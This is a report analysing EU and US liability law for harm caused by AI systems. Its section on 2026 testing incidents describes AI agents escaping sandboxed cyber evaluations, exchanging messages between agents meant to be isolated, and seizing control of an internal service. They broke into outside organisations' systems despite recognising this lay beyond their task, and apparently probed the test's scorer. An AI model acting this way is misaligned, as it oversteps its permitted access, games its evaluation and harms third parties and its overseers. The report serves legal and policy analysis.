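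If the developer had released the same chatbot before 9 December and had not substantially modified it since, the victim would have to claim under the old rules or prove fault. The AI Act already bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. A German court might treat that ban as a law that protects the victim and let him claim damages under it, but he would still have to prove that the developer broke it.

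### A discriminatory rejection

If a hiring system rejects a woman because its developer trained it mostly on men's CVs, she cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. The recitals list discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial loss among the harms that do not by themselves create liability. Her best claim is still against the employer, under equality law. In Germany, compensation for the non-financial harm of discrimination is capped at three months' salary if she would not have got the job even in a fair selection, so suing may not be worth the effort.

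The GDPR also gives her rights over the use of her data. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a recruiter routinely follows an AI score, which would make it harder for the developer or employer to avoid the rule by pointing out that a person formally made the final decision.

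She can also ask how the system used her data. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court said such customers are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. This explanation may be more informative than the one under Article 86 of the AI Act. It is also available now, whereas Article 86 depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems and may be of little use before December 2027.

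Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage from a breach, and the company must prove that it was not responsible. The claimant must show actual damage, though it need not be serious. An essay on the website Transformative Private Law argues that non-material harm should include the wrong of exploiting someone's data for private gain, whatever happens afterwards. On that view, unlawful use of the applicant's data could be a harm even if she would have lost the job anyway.

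Awards can be very small. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook users, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough compensation for losing control of one's data. The applicant could also claim her lost salary, but she would have to prove that she didn't get the job because of the data protection breach. Data protection law may therefore be most useful to her as a source of evidence for the discrimination claim.

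### A company's financial loss

Suppose the AI system that schedules lorries at a container terminal in Strasbourg fails, and the terminal closes for two days. A nearby factory runs out of parts and loses €200,000. It has no contract with the terminal, and nothing it owns is damaged. The factory cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

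In France, the factory can recover the money if it proves that the terminal or the software developer was at fault and that the fault directly caused the loss. It would face the problems of proof that the AI Liability Directive, now withdrawn, was meant to ease. If the factory were across the Rhine in Kehl, German law would probably apply, and the factory would usually recover nothing even if it proved negligence. The directive would not have changed this outcome in Germany.

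A company that buys an AI system can sue the seller for breach of contract, but business contracts often limit the seller's liability. Private customers can face the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Under the new directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if a defect injures someone, but not if the agent only loses a customer's savings. Those customers, like the factory, have to rely on contract terms and national law.

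## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm during testing?

A company harmed by an AI agent during another company's test will usually bear the cost itself, unless it can prove under national law that the developer was at fault. A breach of the AI Act could help prove fault, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. The company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, which allows claims only by individuals, and even they may lose if the developer never put the model on the market. The question of who pays became pressing in 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems during tests.

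### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had designed the test environment to keep them off the open internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that agents had escaped the environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test.

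METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though their written reasoning showed that they had recognised it as outside their task. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. These findings are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the logs and said the tools were often unreliable.

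Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It did not say how much this cost, and on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached its customers' data. In a technical report in August, OpenAI added that agents had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

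OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three unnamed organisations. GovTech reports that the incidents involved production data, malware that a model uploaded publicly, and a compromised company network.

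Google confirmed a similar case on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using login details it found online. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, had made up a target company whose name matched a real internet domain. It had also mistakenly left some test environments connected to the internet. Google said that the three companies suffered no damage and that the model stopped once it worked out that the systems were real. METR examined only the OpenAI case, so Google is the only source for the claim about damage.

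### Why product liability would not help Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, and a real claim might well belong in an American court. To see what EU law offers, suppose the damage occurred on servers in France, so that French law and the EU directives apply.

Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, the EU's main law on defective products, because it is a company. Individual users could in principle, but the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, not the copying of private files. One of the most serious AI incidents so far may therefore have caused almost no damage that the directive covers.

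The directive would cover a patient's injury if an escaped agent caused it by shutting down a hospital's computers. The developer could still avoid liability by proving that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI would have a strong defence for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

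The directive defines putting a product into service as its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A test on the developer's own computers in California would not qualify, but one in a Paris laboratory might, since an AI company tests its models for commercial reasons. However, the definition seems to be meant for ordinary use rather than experiments, and no court has decided whether testing an AI model counts.

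The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to classify. OpenAI sells it, but in the test it ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. The company could argue that this configuration was a separate product it had never supplied to anyone. An injured patient could reply that turning off some safeguards did not make the model a new product.

Even if the court agreed with the patient, she would still have to prove a defect. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the product on sale may not have been defective. The same fact would weaken OpenAI's defence against a fault-based claim, because it would show that the company had a protection available and chose to test without it.

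### When a model leaves its developer's control

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised a related defence in an interview with Soares. Under the Product Liability Directive, he said, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI developer should only have to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it had done to prevent it.

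The EU's Court of Justice has given developers some support. In *Veedfald* (2001), a defective flushing fluid had made a donor kidney in Denmark unusable before the transplant. The Court said the exemption for products not yet in circulation mainly covered cases in which someone else had removed the product from the manufacturing process, and it also mentioned uses contrary to the producer's intention. But it said courts must interpret the exemption strictly, and it did not let the hospital's owner rely on it, even though the fluid had never left the owner's hospitals.

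A manufacturer has a good defence if a thief steals a prototype battery from its factory and the battery burns someone. It is much less clear that an escaped agent resembles the stolen battery, because nobody stole OpenAI's agents. The company started them, told them to find ways of breaking into software and removed some of their safeguards. It did not want them to attack Hugging Face, but a court could reasonably see the attack as a consequence of how OpenAI used its own product.

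Gori's alternative, which looks at what the developer did to prevent the escape, seems fairer to victims. But patients suing under strict liability would then have to argue about the developer's precautions, which strict liability is meant to spare them, and would face most of the difficulties of a fault-based claim. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating that a developer remains responsible for a model that escapes from its tests.

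### What Hugging Face would have to prove under national law

In France, Hugging Face could bring a fault-based claim for all of its losses, including purely financial ones. Identifying the attacker is often the hardest part of a hacking case, but OpenAI has said publicly that its agents were responsible, so the main dispute would be about fault.

OpenAI's own report contains considerable evidence on that point. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal software service to pass messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the same service, and took the service offline. It then restricted the service,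 reported a flaw to the supplier and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI would have a serious defence. It had built an isolated environment, and the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. It had also responded to the problem it found on 5 July. A careful developer should generally test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and no settled standard exists for containing agents this capable. The company concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and a court should judge its conduct by what it knew at the time.

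The restart on 7 July looks hardest to defend. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over part of the test environment, although it says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant. A French court could well find that a reasonable company would have waited until it understood what had happened. The court could also reduce the compensation if Hugging Face was careless about its own security. The agents got in partly through weaknesses that Hugging Face later fixed, but having those weaknesses does not necessarily mean it was negligent.

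Hugging Face would have a weaker claim under German law, which seldom compensates purely financial loss, and copying files does not damage property. A breach of Germany's criminal ban on unauthorised access to protected data could support a claim, but the offence requires intent, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack. German courts also protect an operating business against direct interference. Hugging Face could try to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers on that basis, but it might not succeed.

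In the Google case, by contrast, someone made an obvious mistake, since the fictional target had a real company's domain name and the test was connected to the internet. But the mistake seems to have been Irregular's, so the three companies might have to sue the testing firm rather than Google, or argue that Google should have checked its work. They would have no claim against either firm if they really suffered no damage.

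### Would the withdrawn directive have helped?

Hugging Face could have used the AI Liability Directive, because it was open to companies and covered any loss that national law compensates. It applied to damage from an AI system's output, and its presumption of causation did not depend on the system's release, so it would probably have covered harm during a test. But the directive took its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, and a court might also have read the Act's research exemption into the directive.

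It would still have done little for this claim. Hugging Face would have had to prove OpenAI's fault, which was the most contested part of the case. The disclosure rules would not have helped, because they covered only high-risk systems. The presumption of causation would have applied only if the link between that fault and the attack was excessively difficult to prove.

That condition is hard to meet when the developer has published a detailed account of the incident. If the fault was restarting the tests, the causal link is easy to show, because the agents could not have attacked anyone if the tests had not restarted. The presumption might have helped if the fault was narrower, such as not telling managers about the agents' messages. OpenAI could then argue that the managers would have let the tests continue anyway, and Hugging Face would have trouble proving otherwise.

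The directive's limits would matter more if a developer kept an incident quiet. The victim would then need the developer's logs, but the high-risk condition would stop her from using the directive to get them. MEPs would have to drop this condition from a revived directive if they want it to cover agents in testing. The directive also would not have covered the damage to Hugging Face in July 2026, because governments would have had two years to implement it even if lawmakers had adopted it in early 2025.

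### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

The European Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". It says the lifecycle begins with the main training run, long before release. On this view, a developer whose agents escape from a test may have broken the Act.

Other lawyers think the Act's research exemption means it does not cover testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model enters the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models a company uses for research or prototyping before release. Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something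 on the market.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The agents did end up in real systems, but OpenAI had not planned such a trial. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the EU market. It is hard to see why a company's duty to control the risks of a model it has put on the market should stop whenever it runs another test.

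The Commission's position is therefore fairly strong for GPT-5.6 Sol and much weaker for the prototype, which OpenAI says drove most of the attack. If courts accept this distinction, the Act will have the least effect on models that developers consider unsuitable for release, which may be among the most dangerous to test.

Even if the Act applies, the AI Office's powers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled, don't affect a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. OpenAI has deactivated its prototype. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require next time, such as limits on internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Benifei thinks the AI Office has enough legal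 power but needs more political backing, money and technical expertise.

This dispute also affects compensation. A French court would normally treat a breach of the Act as a fault, so a finding against OpenAI would make Hugging Face's claim considerably easier. In Germany, such a finding would help only if the court decided that the duty was meant to protect companies like Hugging Face. OpenAI could respond that even the Commission's staff see the systemic-risk duties as protecting society in general.

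### The duty to report incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance is sensible, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible.

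What counts as serious is less clear. The definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen passwords and source code do not obviously fit any of these categories.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it had to, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report. If lawyers cannot agree on whether an attack of this size had to be reported, developers can easily decide that smaller ones do not qualify.

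In May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had not filed a formal report, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to report cyber incidents and may fill some of the gap in the law.

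Reporting matters to victims because they cannot sue until they know whose agent caused the damage. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. It found out four days later because OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests and got in touch. Article 55 requires a developer to inform the authorities but not the victim, so if the developer is less cooperative, a victim might never find out whom to sue.

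### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August and has begun to use them by asking companies questions. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered independent external testing, how companies monitor their models after release, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

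Virkkunen named no companies in her Dublin speech on 14 October. That day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

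An information request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has decided that the Act covers testing. The Commission can also ask about security and external testing for models already on the market, so it can collect evidence before settling that question. Stanciuc wrote on 26 October that the Commission was still investigating both companies, and mentioned no finding against either. Uuk calls such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Whatever the Commission decides, Hugging Face would still have to sue to recover its costs.

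### Proposals in Europe

Van Sparrentak's proposed liability act would cover testing and development, so a developer could not avoid liability just because its model had never been on the market. But if the act kept the Product Liability Directive's other limits, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies would still be unable to claim and the cost of investigating a break-in would not count as damage.

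The act would also have to settle whether victims must prove fault. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to argue about what OpenAI should have done on 27 June or 7 July. Strict liability might also discourage developers from running dangerous tests at all, although they could respond by containing the tests better. A milder rule could presume fault whenever an agent escapes, but let the developer prove that it had taken proper care. That seems a reasonable compromise, because only the developer has the logs.

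Altman suggested a liability framework after the Hugging Face attack. According to Politico, cited by Stanciuc, it would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Coverage would depend on what a model can do rather than on whether it is for sale, so it could include a prototype like OpenAI's. But developers run these tests partly to find out what a new model can do. A company could honestly say that it did not know until after the accident that the framework applied, unless the rules covered any model that it had reason to test for such abilities.

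Altman's framework is also narrower than van Sparrentak's idea. It would leave out an agent that cannot carry out cyberattacks but deletes another company's records by mistake. Support from the head of OpenAI makes it harder to argue that the industry could not bear any liability for testing. But how much the framework would help victims depends on details such as the burden of proof and any cap on compensation, and OpenAI would have an interest in both favouring developers.

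### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

The Hugging Face attack has already led to a lawsuit in the United States, though Hugging Face did not bring it. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group is asking the court to stop the agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

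The group relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The EU has no such general rule for fault-based claims. The California law does not create strict liability, because a company can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

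Hugging Face may have good reasons not to sue. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, and the two companies investigated the attack together. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for cyber defenders. A smaller victim without such a relationship might be keener to sue but less able to afford it.

In Congress, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make both the agents' operators and their developers criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Criminal liability goes further than anything MEPs reportedly asked for in October. Covering operators could also matter in cases like Google's, where an outside firm ran the test, if the bill's definition of an operator includes such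 firms.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hugging Face was a third party in this sense because it was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had never agreed to take part.

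## Would new liability rules do more good than harm?

A new liability law would probably help people who have no workable claim under current law, but its costs and benefits depend heavily on its design. Reviving the 2022 directive unchanged would achieve little, and several supporters of tougher rules thought it was weak. Strict liability for high-risk systems would compensate more victims and cost companies more. Most of the evidence on safety and innovation comes from economic models and other industries, so neither side can show that a new law would speed up or slow down European AI.

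### What the official studies measured

Before proposing the directive, the Commission compared three options: easing the burden of proof, easing it and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for particularly risky uses, or easing it first and deciding about strict liability later. It scored them on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality, and preferred the third.

The Commission's economic case was mainly about legal certainty. It cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external obstacle. An economic study for the Commission estimated that harmonised liability rules would raise the production value of relevant cross-border trade by 5% to 7%. The estimate assumes that companies trade more once they know which rules apply. The survey only weakly supports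 that assumption, because a company that worries about lawsuits may not welcome a law that makes suing easier.

Parliament's legal affairs committee requested a second assessment after criticism from stakeholders, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. In that study, which Parliament published in September 2024, Hacker found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability. This criticism is serious because it means the Commission postponed strict liability without fully assessing what it would cost or save.

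Hacker's study proposed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. It would cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, preferably in a single software liability regulation. According to Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the study also recommended that the Commission take account of Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability. Covering all software would avoid arguments about whether a harmful program counts as AI. But it would also bring in many companies whose products are not opaque, and opacity was the Commission's main reason for proposing special rules.

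The legal affairs committee commissioned another study in 2025, from Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) compared four options by their effect on national laws, on compensation and litigation costs, and on innovation. He ranked strict liability for high-risk systems first and a special fault-based rule for those systems second. Under the fault-based rule, the company would have to prove that it had selected, monitored and updated the system properly. He ranked withdrawing the directive third and adopting it unchanged last.

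Bertolini based his ranking on legal and economic theory and the record of the 1985 product liability rules. He assumed that companies can estimate a clear liability in advance, insure against it and include the cost in their prices. The ranking is therefore an expert's judgement of which rules would work best, not a forecast of their costs.

Supporters of liability rules often quote a much larger number. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) cites a 2020 estimate, made by Tatjana Evas for Parliament's research service, that new rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. Evas attributed only €54.8 billion of that to extra research and development, and the rest depended on wider effects, such as fewer accidents. The full figure is nearly 3% of the EU's annual output, which is hard to believe for a change in who pays after an accident. It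 also predates the new Product Liability Directive, which should already provide some of the same benefits.

### Compensation for victims

Compensation is the best reason for a new law, because people with purely financial losses often struggle to prove their claims. Benifei's October interview with Jahangir also covered the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal and the case for a renewed European approach.

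Opponents can fairly ask how many victims lose good claims because they cannot prove them. Some evidence comes from cases under the old product liability rules, although it is mostly about physical goods. Bertolini reports that people brought only 798 cases in 25 countries between 2001 and 2016, or about two per country each year. Claimants won at most 60% of the cases that courts decided under those rules, mainly because they struggled to prove the defect and its link to the damage. In a fifth of judgments on accidents with defective products, courts relied on other laws, such as contract law.

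These numbers are weaker evidence than Bertolini thinks. Companies may settle the strongest claims before they reach a judge, and many injured people may have found contract law easier to use. A success rate of 60% isn't obviously low either. His point about why claimants lost is more convincing, because AI makes defects and causes harder to prove. He cites research on driverless cars showing that investigating an accident involving an AI system typically takes ten to fifteen times more data and effort than a traditional investigation.

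Bertolini also criticises the new Product Liability Directive for keeping the rule that victims cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself. In 2016 Italy's highest court considered a case in which a camper van worth more than €70,000 had caught fire. Under the product liability rules, the owner could seek compensation only for the belongings inside. Similarly, the owner of a driverless car that steers itself into a guard rail could not claim for the car under these rules. The gap is smaller in practice, because the owner can often claim against the seller, at least while the legal guarantee lasts.

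### Why supporters of liability criticised the 2022 text

Many supporters of liability complained that the directive would help too few victims. CEPS called the Commission's proposal overly cautious because it only supplemented national law. CEPS also thought the Commission had overlooked generative AI and the complicated relations between the companies that build and use AI systems. The Future of Life Institute thought the Commission had underestimated how hard it is to get understandable evidence from a self-learning system, especially an advanced general-purpose one.

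Bertolini went further and argued that adopting the text would be worse than having no directive. Claimants would pay for lawyers and experts to use the disclosure rules, then gain little from a presumption that covered only one part of the causal chain. He expected judges to prefer familiar national rules, particularly strict ones. Having an EU law in place would also make it harder to persuade governments to adopt a better one.

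That last worry is reasonable, since the EU took almost 40 years to replace the 1985 directive. But the Commission had planned to review strict liability after five years, and some victims would have benefited in the meantime. Bertolini probably also undervalues disclosure. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so. An employer may honestly be unable to tell a rejected applicant why she got a low score.

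A court order against the developer could give her that evidence. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Voss's adviser Kai Zenner also wanted AI companies to disclose potential evidence and share the liability. He argued that developers are usually best placed to manage the overall risk. This is true of flaws in training data, but the employer is better placed to notice that its staff approve every automated rejection without reading the application.

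### Three designs and their effect on safety spending

Lawmakers could make fault easier to prove, as the Commission proposed in 2022. They could instead make the operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. Bertolini would allow no defence except force majeure and perhaps the victim's total recklessness. Lawmakers could also require insurance, as Parliament and consumer organisations wanted.

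Each design's incentive for a company to prevent harm depends partly on how many victims can win their claims. Suppose a company's AI hiring service wrongly rejects ten good applicants a year, each of whom loses €10,000. All ten can prove that they lost the job because of the system, and national law compensates the loss. A bias test costing €30,000 a year would prevent five of the rejections and save applicants €50,000, so it is worth running.

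Suppose a court would find the company negligent only if it skipped the test. Two applicants can currently prove this negligence, and five could if proof were easier. These figures are invented to show how the rules differ.

| Rule | Compensation or premium without the test | With the test | Saving | Is the €30,000 test worth it for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that is hard to prove | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 | No |
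| Eased proof of fault | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, with insurance at the same price for every company | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | No |
| Strict liability, with insurance priced by risk | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | Yes |

Easing the burden of proof gives this company the same reason to run the test as strict liability does. But only strict liability compensates the five applicants whom the system still rejects. With an eased burden of proof, liability still depends on fault, so they get nothing because the company was careful.

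The result would change if the test were so new that no court expected companies to use it. Under a fault-based rule, the company would then owe nothing even if it skipped the test, so it would have no financial reason to run it. Under strict liability, it would still save €50,000 by running the test. This is a considerable advantage of strict liability for AI, where accepted standards of care are often missing. Easier proof might also achieve less than the table suggests. If it helped only one more applicant to win, the company would save only as much as it spent on the test.

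Strict liability has its own weakness when a company is poor. If this one had only €40,000, it could not pay the applicants in full and would go bankrupt whether or not it ran the test, so the test would save it nothing. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the applicants were paid, but it would encourage testing only if the insurer charged careful companies less.

Real companies may respond to liability much less neatly. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability makes European companies spend more on safety, and thought that safety laws and reputation matter more. But Nannini cites work on medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that lawsuits can lead companies to develop safer products. Both findings could be correct, because a law that produces about two judgments per country each year will hardly influence an engineer's decisions, whereas frequent and expensive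 lawsuits might. If so, a new law would have to produce many more successful claims than the old product liability rules did before it could be expected to make AI safer.

### Whether insurers could carry the risk

Bertolini's case for strict liability depends on insurance. A company that insures thousands of uses together should pay less per user than people who each buy their own policy, and it can add the premium to its prices. How much of the premium it can pass on depends on demand. A hospital that needs a particular diagnostic system may accept a higher price, but a small recruiter may stop using AI and go back to reading applications.

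Who is liable also affects the cost. If the law makes the developer, the user and the maintenance firm all responsible for the same accident, each may buy insurance for the whole loss. Bertolini wants victims to be able to sue one clearly identified company, which could then recover money from the others. Companies would then avoid paying several premiums for one risk.

He also rejects caps on compensation. Parliament's 2020 limit of €2 million could be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless-car crash with several victims. Unlimited compensation is fair to victims, but insurers find an unlimited risk harder to price, especially when they have few past claims to learn from. Lawmakers may have to accept a cap if they want insurance to be compulsory, but they could at least set different caps for different uses.

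Zenner accepted in June 2025 that companies would probably need insurance under a liability law, but he thought this was manageable because, according to the European Commission, 85% of products and services sold on the EU's internal market already have it. That figure is for insurance in general, and it does not show that existing policies cover losses caused by AI or that insurers will keep covering them.

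Insurers took different approaches to AI risk in 2025. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude certain AI claims, while insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from malfunctioning AI tools. New insurance markets often start this way, with some companies avoiding a risk and others charging to cover it. Neither development is a guide to what compulsory insurance would cost a European start-up under a law that does not yet exist, which is probably the most important missing number in the debate over strict liability.

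### Legal certainty across 27 countries

Supporters also argue that EU rules would be simpler for companies. Lagodinsky wrote that businesses do not know which of 27 legal systems they will face or how inventive a judge might be. He thought this uncertainty would put off European investors, who are already cautious. CEPS added that companies have to deal with 27 systems of court procedure.

National laws are likely to move further apart as governments respond to AI separately. Bertolini points to Germany's law on automated driving and an Italian AI bill that was under discussion in 2025. The differences could affect how companies design products. Manufacturers that are always liable for crashes may prefer driverless cars without a steering wheel, since a passenger who takes over adds to the risk. Owners may want to keep some control if they are the ones liable. Once courts, insurers and companies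 have adapted to a national rule, it becomes harder to replace it with a European one.

This is a good argument for harmonisation, but a poor one for the 2022 directive, which would have left most of the national differences in place. Bertolini thought the directive might even have increased uncertainty, because judges would have had to fit its presumptions into national laws that define fault differently. CEPS, Hacker and Bertolini all prefer a regulation for this reason.

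New liability rules are unlikely to bring a large economic gain. Nannini cites estimates that regulatory fragmentation of all kinds reduces the EU's output by 5% to 10%, but AI liability can account for only a small part of that. He also discusses an argument by the legal scholar Rimkutė that courts will reach some of the directive's intended results anyway, because EU law requires national remedies to be effective. The outcomes would still vary between countries, and companies would have to wait for the judgments to learn them.

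### The cost to small firms

Opponents of new rules have a legitimate worry about European start-ups. A large developer can pay lawyers in every country and survive a few defeats in court, but one successful claim could close a small company. Nannini reports that complying with regulation costs small and medium-sized firms 2.5% of their turnover, compared with 1.8% for large firms.

However, Zenner stressed that the directive would not have required companies to change how they design or produce AI. A firm whose system never harmed anyone would have owed no compensation, though it might still have paid for insurance, better records and a defence against the occasional unfounded lawsuit. These costs should be smaller than those of a law that makes every company complete assessments before it can sell anything.

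Nannini uses the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to estimate what fragmented liability rules might cost. He cites research that found the law reduced company profits by 8.1% on average and by 8.5% for small firms. This is weak evidence for his argument. The GDPR is a single regulation for the whole EU, so its cost cannot show how much money harmonisation would save. If anything, it suggests that a uniform law can be expensive. The effect on small firms was also only slightly larger than the average.

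For small firms, the more important question is which company in the chain pays. Under Bertolini's approach, the victim would usually sue the last business that used the system to serve her, such as a local clinic or a small recruitment agency. That business could then sue the developer, but CEPS warns that a dominant developer could make its customers give up this right in their contracts.

Zenner wanted to ban such unfair terms and to impose joint liability that also covered the large companies further up the chain. This would protect the recruitment agency better than making a single operator responsible, but it would bring back the overlapping insurance that Bertolini hoped to avoid. A reasonable compromise would let the victim sue one company and guarantee that company's right to recover damages from the developer. Without that guarantee, strict liability could easily hurt the small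 European businesses that supporters say they want to help.

### Competition with American and Chinese developers

Virkkunen and others have argued that more liability could discourage investment when Europe is already behind. Nannini reports that private investors put about $67 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, but only $8 billion in Europe. About 30% of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion moved to the United States between 2008 and 2021. The AI Liability Directive never took effect, so it cannot have caused either problem. Supporters also cannot expect a liability law alone to bring the money or the companies back.

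Under a European liability law, an American developer whose system harms someone in Lyon would normally face the same rules as a French one. European firms would still be affected more, because they tend to earn a larger share of their income in Europe. Foreign developers might also delay some products there, which would give local competitors an opportunity but deprive European companies of tools that their rivals elsewhere can use.

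Research on other industries suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how much it costs companies. Nannini cites a 1993 study of American companies by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in which low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. At the best level, companies spent about 15% more on research and development relative to their size. Nobody knows what that level would be for AI companies under European law, and the results may not carry over because American lawsuits tend to be more expensive.

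Nannini also cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies, which found that environmental regulation has a small positive effect on innovation. But a limit on pollution works very differently from a duty to compensate accident victims. These studies are good evidence against the claim that liability always stifles innovation, but they don't support the claim that a new AI law would boost it.

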